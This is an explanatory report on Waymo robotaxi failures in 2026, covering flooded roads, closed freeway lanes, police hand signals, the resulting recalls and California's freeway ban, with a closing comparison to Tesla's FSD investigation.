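
On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather-related limits and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. These restrictions narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive themselves.

This precaution was sensible because it protected the whole fleet without waiting for engineers to solve a difficult perception problem. But it didn't change what a car would do if it came to a flooded road anyway.

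The number of times the fleet drives into floodwater is roughly

floods on the fleet's routes × share of floods the cars fail to avoid × chance of misjudging the water.

The interim remedy reduces only how often cars encounter floods. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted cars would encounter 100 floods and misjudge a quarter of them, driving into 25. If restrictions kept them away from 80 of those floods, they would drive into five. Reducing that number further requires better warnings or better judgement.

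Waymo was already using flood warnings before the accident, and paused its San Francisco service because of one in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. It also had reason to know that warnings weren't enough, because cars with passengers had got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. About two weeks before the April accident, floodwater stranded another empty car in San Antonio, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported. Flooded roads were a recurring problem for the fleet, even though they may be rare for any one driver.

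The new restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after the San Antonio accident. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo uses those alerts to plan its service. A burst water main could also flood a street without any weather alert.

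Waymo said only this car needed recovery and the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). One passenger, Rachel Knudsen, said her car got past one pool but slowed less than she expected for a second pool and hit the water. She also said the second pool wasn't incredibly deep (The Washington Times, 2026), so it may have been shallow enough for the car to get through.

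After the storm, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta for a week. It also paused service in Texas, but Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a precaution against forecast storms. The Texas pause therefore doesn't show that more cars had driven into floods there.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specializes in automated driving, called the pause responsible in the short term. But he pointed out that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, because people still need to travel then. He also said Waymo would need more data on flooded roads, probably from a lot of driving, some of it by people under supervision.

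Smith's point about data suggests another drawback to avoiding floods. As Waymo gets better at keeping its cars away from floods, the cars record fewer of them, and its engineers have less data for training the cars to assess water on the road. Test drives can partly make up for this. While the San Antonio service was closed to passengers, for example, Waymo kept cars on the roads with trained specialists inside.

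### Whether Waymo has filed a final remedy

Waymo's recall report said the final remedy was still under development. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Ten days later, after the Atlanta flood, Waymo said it was still working on software updates.

It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed the amended report. Press coverage from November 2026 doesn't mention one. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says the company addressed the San Antonio problem with a software update, but the only update the recall documents describe is the weather limits and map changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones, does list specific software improvements.

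### Stopping for water that other drivers crossed

A software fix that made the cars stop whenever water might be too deep could also make them stop where people can drive through. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane of North Lamar, apparently because of water over the road. Witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A person waiting behind the Waymo car could have watched those drivers and concluded that the water was probably shallow.

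A larger disruption followed in San Francisco on 18 November. About 2.3 inches of rain fell downtown, nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it didn't suspend the service until about 11 a.m. The mayor said that at least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff moved it remotely into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts.

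Water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. That car may have been too cautious, but another that stopped on Bayshore Boulevard may have been unable to move. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described it as disabled.

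Waymo hasn't said whether it made the cars more likely to stop after April, but these cases show why that change alone wouldn't be enough. A car that always slows down and continues when water might be too deep will sometimes drive into a flood, while one that always stops will sometimes block a road that others can use. If the water is rising, stopping can be dangerous and the car needs to turn round. To choose well, the car needs a reasonable estimate of the water's depth and how it is likely to move. A lack of understanding therefore seems to explain more here than in Tempe, where better tracking would have fixed a central fault.

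Waymo went back to avoiding bad weather when the next storms approached. It suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### People drive into floods too

Many drivers make the same mistake as the car in San Antonio. The National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that more than half of all flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous floodwater. It warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away SUVs and pickup trucks. The agency has campaigned for years under the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown", which suggests that people often misjudge floods.

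Many of these drivers presumably saw the water, so people can also detect a hazard but underestimate it. They may be in a hurry, or have crossed the same road safely before. Watching other drivers can mislead them, because a tall truck may get through water that would float a small car.

But drowning figures leave out the drivers who turned back. So although they show that people's judgement is far from perfect, we can't use them to work out how often it fails, or whether Waymo's cars handle floods better or worse than people do.

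Waymo's report of no injuries in San Antonio or Atlanta also doesn't show whether its cars handle floods as well as people do, because flood deaths on the road are so rare. If floods kill roughly 100 people a year in the United States and half of them are in vehicles, that is about one death for every 65 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars have driven less than 1% of that distance, so we would expect no flood deaths even if they were much worse than people at judging water.

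Waymo has one advantage when a storm is forecast, because it can take its whole fleet off the road with a single decision. When it did this in San Francisco that November, the mayor could only urge everyone else to avoid unnecessary travel.

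## Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo stopped its freeway rides twice in 2026, both times because its cars had driven into lanes or ramps that road crews had closed. It had opened these rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said then that driverless freeway travel was "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*.

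These failures are a good test of how well a fix works in new situations. Waymo changed how its cars handle freeway closures after the first failures in April 2026, and again after more in May. After each change, its cars drove into other closures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
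| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Paused freeway driving, filed recall 26E035 and updated the software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven entries into closed lanes | Paused freeway driving nationwide, after California had banned it there, and filed recall 26E086 |

### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Recall 26E035 covers 3,871 vehicles, all the Waymo cars that could then use freeways without a driver. Waymo says in its report to NHTSA that the cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo's response included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", but Waymo doesn't explain in the report what that involved.

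The seven cars in the Bay Area were already travelling on the freeway beside a closed lane when they drove into it between the cones. Elliot Slade, who was riding home to San Francisco in a Waymo that month, described a similar event in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place". He saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and then the Waymo sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

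The changes Waymo made after Phoenix didn't prevent the Bay Area entries. This is only weak evidence about what the software can learn, because Waymo described those changes as operational. If Waymo mainly supplied its cars with each night's schedule of ramp closures, that wouldn't help a car that came across a row of cones in the next lane.

Five of the Phoenix entries happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Because the cars share their software, the seven entries may all have come from misjudging the same scene. Waymo hasn't said whether the cars entered at the same place or how much time passed between entries. If they used the same gap, an automatic warning after the first entry could have kept the other cars away, even if the software still handled cones just as poorly.

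### How the two causes combine

Waymo reported to NHTSA that, in the seven Bay Area entries, its cars failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. That wording makes it impossible to tell how many of the entries each cause explains.

A car can fail to recognize a construction zone even if it detects every cone. US guidance for road crews allows cones to stand up to about 130 feet (40 metres) apart alongside a closed lane where traffic travels at 65 mph. A person sees those cones as a boundary, but if the software treats them only as objects to avoid hitting, the car could drive through a gap that long, particularly in slow traffic.

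The other cause is how the planning system weighs one danger against another. Waymo hasn't said which hazards its cars were avoiding, but they could include a vehicle braking hard ahead or a lorry moving across from the side. Both are common just before a closure, where drivers have to merge into fewer lanes. The open lane may therefore look most dangerous just where the closed lane beside it looks clear. Slade's description of merging traffic fits this explanation.

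The two causes also affect each other. Suppose the software gives a probability *P* that a lane is closed, *C* is the cost it assigns to entering a closed lane, and *H* is the cost of staying in the open lane with the hazard. It will stay out of the closed lane only if

*P* × *C* > *H*.

If *H* is 5 and *C* is 10 (invented numbers), the car stays out only when *P*, the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, is above 50%. If engineers correct the ranking by raising *C* to 100, the car stays out whenever *P* is above 5%, so it can avoid a closed lane even when the estimate is low. But if the software barely recognizes the closure and puts *P* at 1%, the car still enters, and only better recognition would help.

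Engineers can't make *C* enormous, because the car would then avoid any lane that had even a slight chance of being closed. Traffic cones often stand beside open lanes, and a car that braked hard for every cone would endanger the drivers behind it.

### What marks a lane as closed

Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that lanes, cones and signs in work zones can change quickly. A crew may close the left lane on Monday and the right lane on Tuesday. Some crews use cones and others use barrels or concrete barriers. Old lane markings may still be visible under the new ones. A car's map usually shows the road as it was before the work began.

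The purpose of a lane closure varies much less than its layout. A crew closes a lane to keep traffic away from people and machinery, or from a stretch of road that isn't safe to use. Someone who knows this can make sense of a layout they have never seen.

Drivers also rarely depend on a single clue. Suppose that one freeway lane in 1,000 is closed at any given moment, so the odds that a particular lane is closed start at 1 to 999. Each clue multiplies those odds by how much more often it occurs with closed lanes than with open ones. Let the multipliers be 20 for a row of cones along the edge, 50 for a flashing arrow board, 10 for a truck parked in the lane with its lights on, and 3 for an empty lane next to a queue. These figures are invented. Together they give

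20 × 50 × 10 × 3 = 30,000,

which raises the odds to about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. The arrow board alone would raise the probability to only about 5%. A system that judged each clue separately could therefore dismiss all four, although together they leave little doubt. (The real total would be lower, because cones and arrow boards tend to appear together and the second adds less once a driver has noticed the first.)

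A trained network can learn to combine clues like this without knowing why crews close lanes. Knowing the reason helps most when the clues are incomplete or seem to conflict. For example, a driver who finds a wide gap in a row of cones can guess that the crew left it for work trucks, or that a passing vehicle knocked a cone over. Either way, the gap isn't meant for ordinary traffic. A driver who sees no workers also won't conclude that the lane has reopened, since the crew may be half a mile further on.

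### The June remedy

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. According to the amended recall report, the software now recognizes freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that has entered one.

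These measures probably differ in how well they transfer to new situations. Advance information about a closure lets the car avoid the road, however strange the cones look. But it doesn't help with an emergency closure, or when a crew starts early or closes a different lane than planned. Better recognition could cover those cases if the network has learned what closures have in common, but if it has mostly learned the layouts in its training examples, it may fail on the next unusual one.

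Slowing down makes more sense here than it did in the San Antonio flood, where the water could carry the car away at any speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph, not counting any delay before it brakes. A lower speed also makes remote assistance more useful. If an assistant takes ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car at 65 mph will have travelled about 290 metres through the construction zone.

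Waymo reports that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned first in Phoenix, on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the company told TechCrunch the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days, and said the new software included "advanced scene recognition". Waymo added Austin in September.

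### More entries in October and November

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

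At least some of these events involved the situation the June update was supposed to handle. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The date of the Burlingame entries is uncertain. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, gave it as 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If that is right, the three entries were among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November, and the three on 9 November were separate. But both accounts involve three cars, and it would be odd for the DMV, which acted on 11 November, to leave out three further entries from two days earlier if they had taken place in California. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds to the uncertainty,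 as it places the Burlingame entries on "separate occasions". The DMV's date is the best available, though it may be a mistake for 9 November. The recall's total is eleven either way.

Waymo therefore had thirteen known entries into closed lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars came across about as many closures in both periods, the June remedy achieved very little. But they may have come across many more in the autumn, because Waymo's fleet had grown and its freeway service had expanded to Austin. To measure the improvement, we would need the number of closures the cars passed correctly, which Waymo hasn't published.

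The new recall also includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation ADS, while 26E035 covered only the fifth. If sixth-generation cars made some of the autumn entries, those entries are weaker evidence of whether the original repair worked. Rivers doesn't break the entries down by generation or explain why the count starts on 1 October. If there were no entries between late June and the end of September, a later software change may have brought the problem back, much as a new release caused trouble around school buses in 2025.

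### California's freeway ban

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from all California freeways, for testing as well as rides. The agency said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. It also cited a Waymo car's attempt to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 on 6 November.

The DMV stressed that the Burlingame entries happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" in a statement quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

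The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, while it reviewed the cars' performance. It kept offering rides on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week, and continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Koopman told The New York Times that the ban was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and called this a good thing (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). He expected the pause to hurt Waymo's airport business most.

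CBS News reported that, to get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. That requires more than fixing what went wrong at Burlingame. A car could pass a simulation of that closure and still fail at the next one, so the useful evidence would come from closures that engineers didn't use to develop the fix.

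Waymo's cars would also need to pass roughly 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Passing the same closure 3,000 times wouldn't count. If a car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly entering each closure, its chance of passing *n* in a row without a mistake would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to about 5% at 3,000 closures. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high, because a fleet that passed 100 closures a night would wrongly enter one about every ten nights.

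As of 30 November, Waymo's freeway rides were still suspended and the company was still developing a remedy.

### Is this just a detection fault?

One could reasonably argue that none of this requires human-like understanding. Road crews use a fairly small set of equipment, much of it bright orange and designed to be easy to see. Transport agencies know about many closures in advance. Waymo named specific faults in recognition and ranking, which engineers can work on. On this view, the June update was an incomplete repair, and more training examples will complete it.

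The autumn entries don't rule this out, since software often needs more than one correction and the cars may have passed thousands of closures without trouble. But the recurrence makes a single, simple fault less likely, because some cars still drove into an active construction closure after Waymo had identified the problem, kept its cars off freeways for more than a month and updated all of them.

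Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, offers the opposite diagnosis. He told the television station KGO that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements about it, but that "many times, it can't understand context." His explanation fits a car that detects cones and drives between them, but it fits the Phoenix events less well, because Waymo says those cars didn't recognize the closure signs.

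The details of the autumn entries could help decide between these explanations. If the cars failed at ordinary closures similar to those in May, then the June update didn't work well even on familiar layouts, and detection or ranking is the more likely cause. If they handled those closures but failed where the crew had used different equipment or left an unusual gap, then the software had learned particular layouts without learning what they have in common. Waymo calls the circumstances "unusual", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That suggests a failure of transfer, but the description is brief and Waymo has an interest in making the events sound rare.

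For now, poor transfer is the more plausible explanation for at least part of the problem. The repairs after April didn't cover the cones in May, and the repairs after May didn't cover everything the cars encountered in the autumn. A driver who knew what closures are for would have needed neither repair. Software may not need to reason about workers and machinery to stay out of their way, since a network trained on enough varied closures might behave just as well, but we don't know how many closures it would need.

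### How human drivers do in work zones

Human drivers also have many accidents around roadworks. In the early 2020s, the United States had roughly 100,000 work-zone crashes a year, which killed about 900 people. Nearly all the drivers involved must have known what cones mean. Many of these crashes happen in the open lanes, for instance when someone driving too fast or looking at a phone runs into the back of a queue. Software that never gets distracted could prevent many of them even if it sometimes misreads a closure.

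We can't tell from these figures whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than people do. The figures include drivers who crashed while driving correctly through a work zone, and they leave out anyone who drove into a closed lane without hitting anything.

Waymo says the events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, but eleven events are too few to establish that entering a closed lane in this way is safe. If each one carried a 10% chance of a collision, the chance of no collisions in all eleven would still be 31%. The risk also depends on whether anyone was working in that part of the lane, which has little to do with how well the car drives.

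People can misread a closure too, especially if someone else has already driven into it. In April 2024, before Waymo offered driverless rides on Bay Area freeways, one of its cars was returning to a depot in San Francisco when its only way forward led onto Highway 101, so it pulled over into a coned-off area. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The human drivers presumably took the car ahead as a sign that the road was open, which is usually a sensible inference. Waymo staff took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

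## Police directing traffic by hand or with patrol cars

Drivers must follow the signals of a police officer directing traffic, even if the traffic light shows the opposite. In one respect, following hand signals is harder for an ADS than handling a closed lane, because a signal lasts only a second or two, while cones stay in place. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer, then moved off and collided with another vehicle. In November, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that officers were driving in a way that held back traffic on a California freeway.

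### The collision of 8 May

Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction when a Waymo car arrived. One signalled it to stop, and it halted at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Vehicles crossing the junction then blocked its view of the officer. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car rolled forward, although the officer hadn't signalled it to go. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, as AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes.

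Waymo filed recall 26E087 over this fault on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the automated driving system didn't fully keep following an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event, though the public copy leaves out the day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo car stopped, went ahead after the cross traffic cleared, and slowed to yield when a passenger car entered from the side. One of the officers had directed the other driver into the junction. The two cars collided while the Waymo car was moving at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed.

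That report doesn't mention a stop signal or a blocked view. Anyone searching crash reports for cars that disobeyed the police could easily miss this one, so the count of one collision depends on Waymo's own analysis. The count also leaves out cases where a car moved off without permission but hit nothing.

The car recognized the officer's signal and at first obeyed it, so more training pictures of officers with raised hands probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. The failure is more like the one in San Francisco in 2023, when Cruise's software had no way to track a woman who had disappeared under the car.

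### Keeping an instruction in force

A red light stays on for as long as drivers have to wait, but an officer can raise a hand to stop one line of cars and then turn away to direct another, while the first line must stay stopped. Software that checked only what the officer was signalling at each moment would miss that the order to stop still applied, even with a perfect view.

To avoid this, the software needs a lasting record of the officer. Tracking software usually drops an object that it hasn't detected for a while, because otherwise it would accumulate records of objects that have left the street. A single lorry shouldn't cause much trouble, since one that is 16 metres long and crosses at 20 mph blocks any one line of sight for less than two seconds. A steady stream of vehicles could hide the officer for much longer, and the person who then comes into view may be standing somewhere else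 or be a different officer.

The software also has to record the officer's command and which vehicles it applies to, separately from the position of the officer's hand. A raised palm might apply to all traffic on an approach road or only to cars turning left. If the traffic light turns green while the officer is out of sight, the stored command should still take priority.

The hardest part is deciding when the command to stop ends. It ends when the officer or a colleague waves the car on, or when the police leave and the traffic lights apply again. An empty junction doesn't end it. Drivers do wait for an empty junction at an ordinary stop sign, and the car may have applied that rule. When officers are in charge, a gap often means that they have stopped one line of traffic to let another go. That fits the Austin report, in which an officer had just sent the other car in.

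Letting the command expire after a fixed time wouldn't work well. Suppose that officers hold each line of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and that the chance of release is the same in every second. If the car has no view of the officer for *t* seconds, the probability that the command still applies is

e^(−*t*/40).

With these invented numbers, the officer's signal to stop would still apply 88% of the time after 5 seconds and 37% of the time after 40 seconds, so a car that moved off after 40 seconds would be disobeying the officer more than one time in three.

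If a command to stop never expires, the Waymo car could wait indefinitely after the officer gets into a patrol car hidden behind a bus and drives away. A human driver would notice that the lights were working normally and that cars in the next lane had started to move, or would edge forward to see round the bus. The Waymo car could ask remote assistance, but the assistant would have the same blocked view unless they could replay the earlier video.

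Software that held the car until someone released it would have prevented the crash of 8 May. That would have required little understanding, and at worst the car would have waited a little longer. In that sense, this was an ordinary design fault, like Uber's software discarding an object's past positions. General knowledge of what officers do matters more when nobody gives the release signal.

### What the update changed

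Waymo started sending out new software in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. It filed the recall after it had finished the update. AutoSpies attributes the timing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

The Straits Times says the update makes the cars respond better to manual commands at junctions from police and other emergency personnel. That could mean a car now waits for a release signal, or only that it keeps obeying the command for longer. A general rule of waiting for release could also help when a road worker holding a "stop" paddle steps behind a digger, whereas a longer timer would mainly help with longer interruptions.

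If the fleet kept up its early-2026 pace of four million miles a week, it drove about 100 million miles between the crash and the end of the update. One collision was linked to the fault over that distance, which suggests that the fault rarely caused damage. As with the school buses, comparing the cars with human drivers would require knowing how many hand-directed junctions each group crossed. Human drivers can also misread an officer, for example by responding to a wave meant for the next lane.

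### When the officer is in plain view

A self-driving car can also misread the gesture. One common method is to estimate where a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists are in each camera image, then have a trained network classify the movement over several images. One image isn't enough because a raised arm could be the start of either "stop" or "come on". A network trained on a fixed list of gestures can struggle if an officer signals with a torch, has one hand full, or waves in an unusual way. People can often work out what the officer wants from other cues, such as where the officer is looking and which cars have already stopped.

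In Los Angeles in January 2026, a Waymo car approaching a green light slowed for a uniformed officer who was directing traffic and standing partly in the road. It stopped before the junction, partly in the next lane, and an SUV coming from behind hit its rear corner, according to a crash report to NHTSA (2026). Waymo says the car slowed to yield to the officer, but that doesn't establish whether it had recognized an instruction or was only avoiding a person in the road. Mobileye now assigns these two abilities to separate layers of software.

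BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a video that appears to show a Waymo car following a traffic light where officers seem to have stopped traffic. With a green turn signal, the car moves slowly into the junction towards oncoming vehicles, then reverses after an officer walks up to it. It is unclear from the description whether any officer had signalled to the car, so it may have misread a gesture or never received one.

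Officials in San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's cars sometimes ignore hand signals, according to AI Directory's *first responders say waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but if it is accurate, officers hidden from view are probably not the only problem.

### How a traffic break works

California's highway patrol often slows a whole freeway with a "traffic break". One or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The traffic ahead drives on, leaving an empty stretch of road in front of the patrol cars. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers use this gap to remove debris or clear a crash. Sometimes they only want to slow drivers down before an accident round a blind corner.

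The length of the gap depends on where the break begins. If the patrol cars start *D* miles before the debris and travel at speed *v*, while the traffic ahead continues at speed *u*, the crew has

*D*/*v* − *D*/*u*

to work. For example, a break that starts two miles back, with patrol cars at 25 mph and other traffic at 65 mph, gives the crew about three minutes. A car that slipped past halfway and sped up to 65 mph would arrive about a minute and a half into that time, when someone might be standing in the lane.

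### The attempt to pass on Interstate 280

On 6 November, officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* instead attributes the break to workers and a construction vehicle on the road ahead. Either way, people could have been on the freeway.

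A passenger in the first row of held-up traffic filmed the incident. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The highway patrol confirmed that several officers used their vehicles to block the car, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic.

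The video is poor evidence of how fast the car was going. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that one widely shared copy was labeled as sped up. Jalopnik's headline has the car speeding past, which doesn't fit Potter's description of it edging forward.

The highway patrol said the car "ultimately complied", but this doesn't show that the software recognized the instruction, because a car will stay behind a patrol vehicle blocking its path even if it treats the vehicle only as an obstacle. The car's hesitation before the gap closed is slightly better evidence that the software detected something unusual. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo about the event, so the officers had to control the car with their own vehicles.

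Waymo hasn't publicly explained the attempt. The car may have applied a rule meant for a different situation. US drivers generally have to change lanes or slow down when they pass a stopped emergency vehicle with its lights flashing. During a traffic break, however, officers are trying to prevent drivers from changing lanes to get past them. The empty freeway beyond the officers might also have looked like the safest place to drive, although it was empty only because they were holding everyone back.

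Waymo finished installing its hand-signal update that same day, so the car may already have had it. The update was for junctions, so the freeway incident doesn't show that it failed at junctions. But if the software had learned the general rule that police can order traffic to wait, it should also have applied that rule when police gave the order by weaving a patrol car. Either it hadn't learned the rule or it didn't recognize the weaving as an order.

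### Working it out the first time

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first time he met one, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars. The officers were swerving across the road with their lights on, and he inferred that they wanted everyone to stay behind them. He could work this out without knowing about the debris or what the manoeuvre was called, much as viewers in the food-truck experiment inferred a student's goal from the path the student took.

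This is one motoring journalist's memory of an event that went well. Other cars may also have slowed down around him, making the right response easier to guess. Patrol cars weave across all the lanes, instead of staying in one with their lights on, because some people would otherwise drive past. This casts doubt on Hogan's belief that any other driver would have held back too.

Hogan concludes that robotaxis will have to meet and solve a million such situations one by one, as people did. But he responded correctly to a traffic break before anyone had taught him about them, which suggests that people often don't learn this way. His experience also suggests that a fairly simple rule would have been enough on Interstate 280. A car that never overtook a moving police vehicle with its lights flashing would have stayed behind it, even if the car couldn't recognize a traffic break. However, the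 same rule would leave the car stuck behind a patrol car escorting a wide load in the right-hand lane, even if the officer was waving traffic past on the left.

Some police instructions conflict with limits that human drivers don't have. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Since 11 November, this could happen to any of Waymo's driverless cars in California. A person would follow the officer and take the next exit, but the car would have to disobey the officer, break the state's freeway ban, or stop and block the diversion while it waited for help.

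## Training on more data and on simulated rare events

After each failure, Waymo corrected its software to handle the situation its cars had just encountered. A developer could instead try to train the software on so many situations that few remain unfamiliar. The training data can come from real roads or from simulation. Tesla has relied most heavily on real roads, because its customers' cars can collect data wherever they go.

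### Tesla's cameras and its customers' cars

Tesla's main self-driving product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic signals, but it is only driver assistance, because a person at the wheel must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla also runs a taxi service with driverless cars.

Older versions of Tesla's FSD used a lot of hand-written code to choose the car's path. Version 12, which reached customers in 2024, replaced most of this code with an end-to-end model trained on millions of video clips from customers' cars. For example, a car can save a short recording when its driver takes over, and Tesla can then collect similar scenes from other cars. The model learns to choose paths like those of good human drivers in the same scenes, and Tesla sends the retrained version to customers' cars.

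A larger fleet encounters rare situations more often. Suppose something happens once in a billion miles. If 2.9 million Teslas each cover 12,000 miles a year, they will encounter it about 35 times a year. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter it about once every five years. But Tesla can learn from an encounter only if the car saves the right clip, and 35 examples may be too few to train a network.

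The network can also learn only from what the sensors record. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. The software therefore has to estimate distances from images. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, and people drive mainly by sight too, but the car has no lidar or radar to detect what the cameras miss.

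### Red lights and rail crossings

A huge fleet does not seem to be enough to teach the software to handle even traffic signals, which the cars pass constantly. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. At least some of the cars had stopped completely first, as Waymo's cars often did at school buses.

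Several incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about it may have repeatedly misled the software. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, though NHTSA doesn't describe what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected only how its cars handle that junction, they could still have trouble at a similar one elsewhere.

None of this shows whether FSD runs red lights more often than people do. Crashes involving red-light running kill more than 1,000 people a year in the United States. The list of incidents leaves out how far the cars drove with FSD on, and a driver who brakes in time may never file a complaint.

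The count had risen to 62 complaints by December 2025, and NHTSA later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions, Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The investigation appears to be still at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation.

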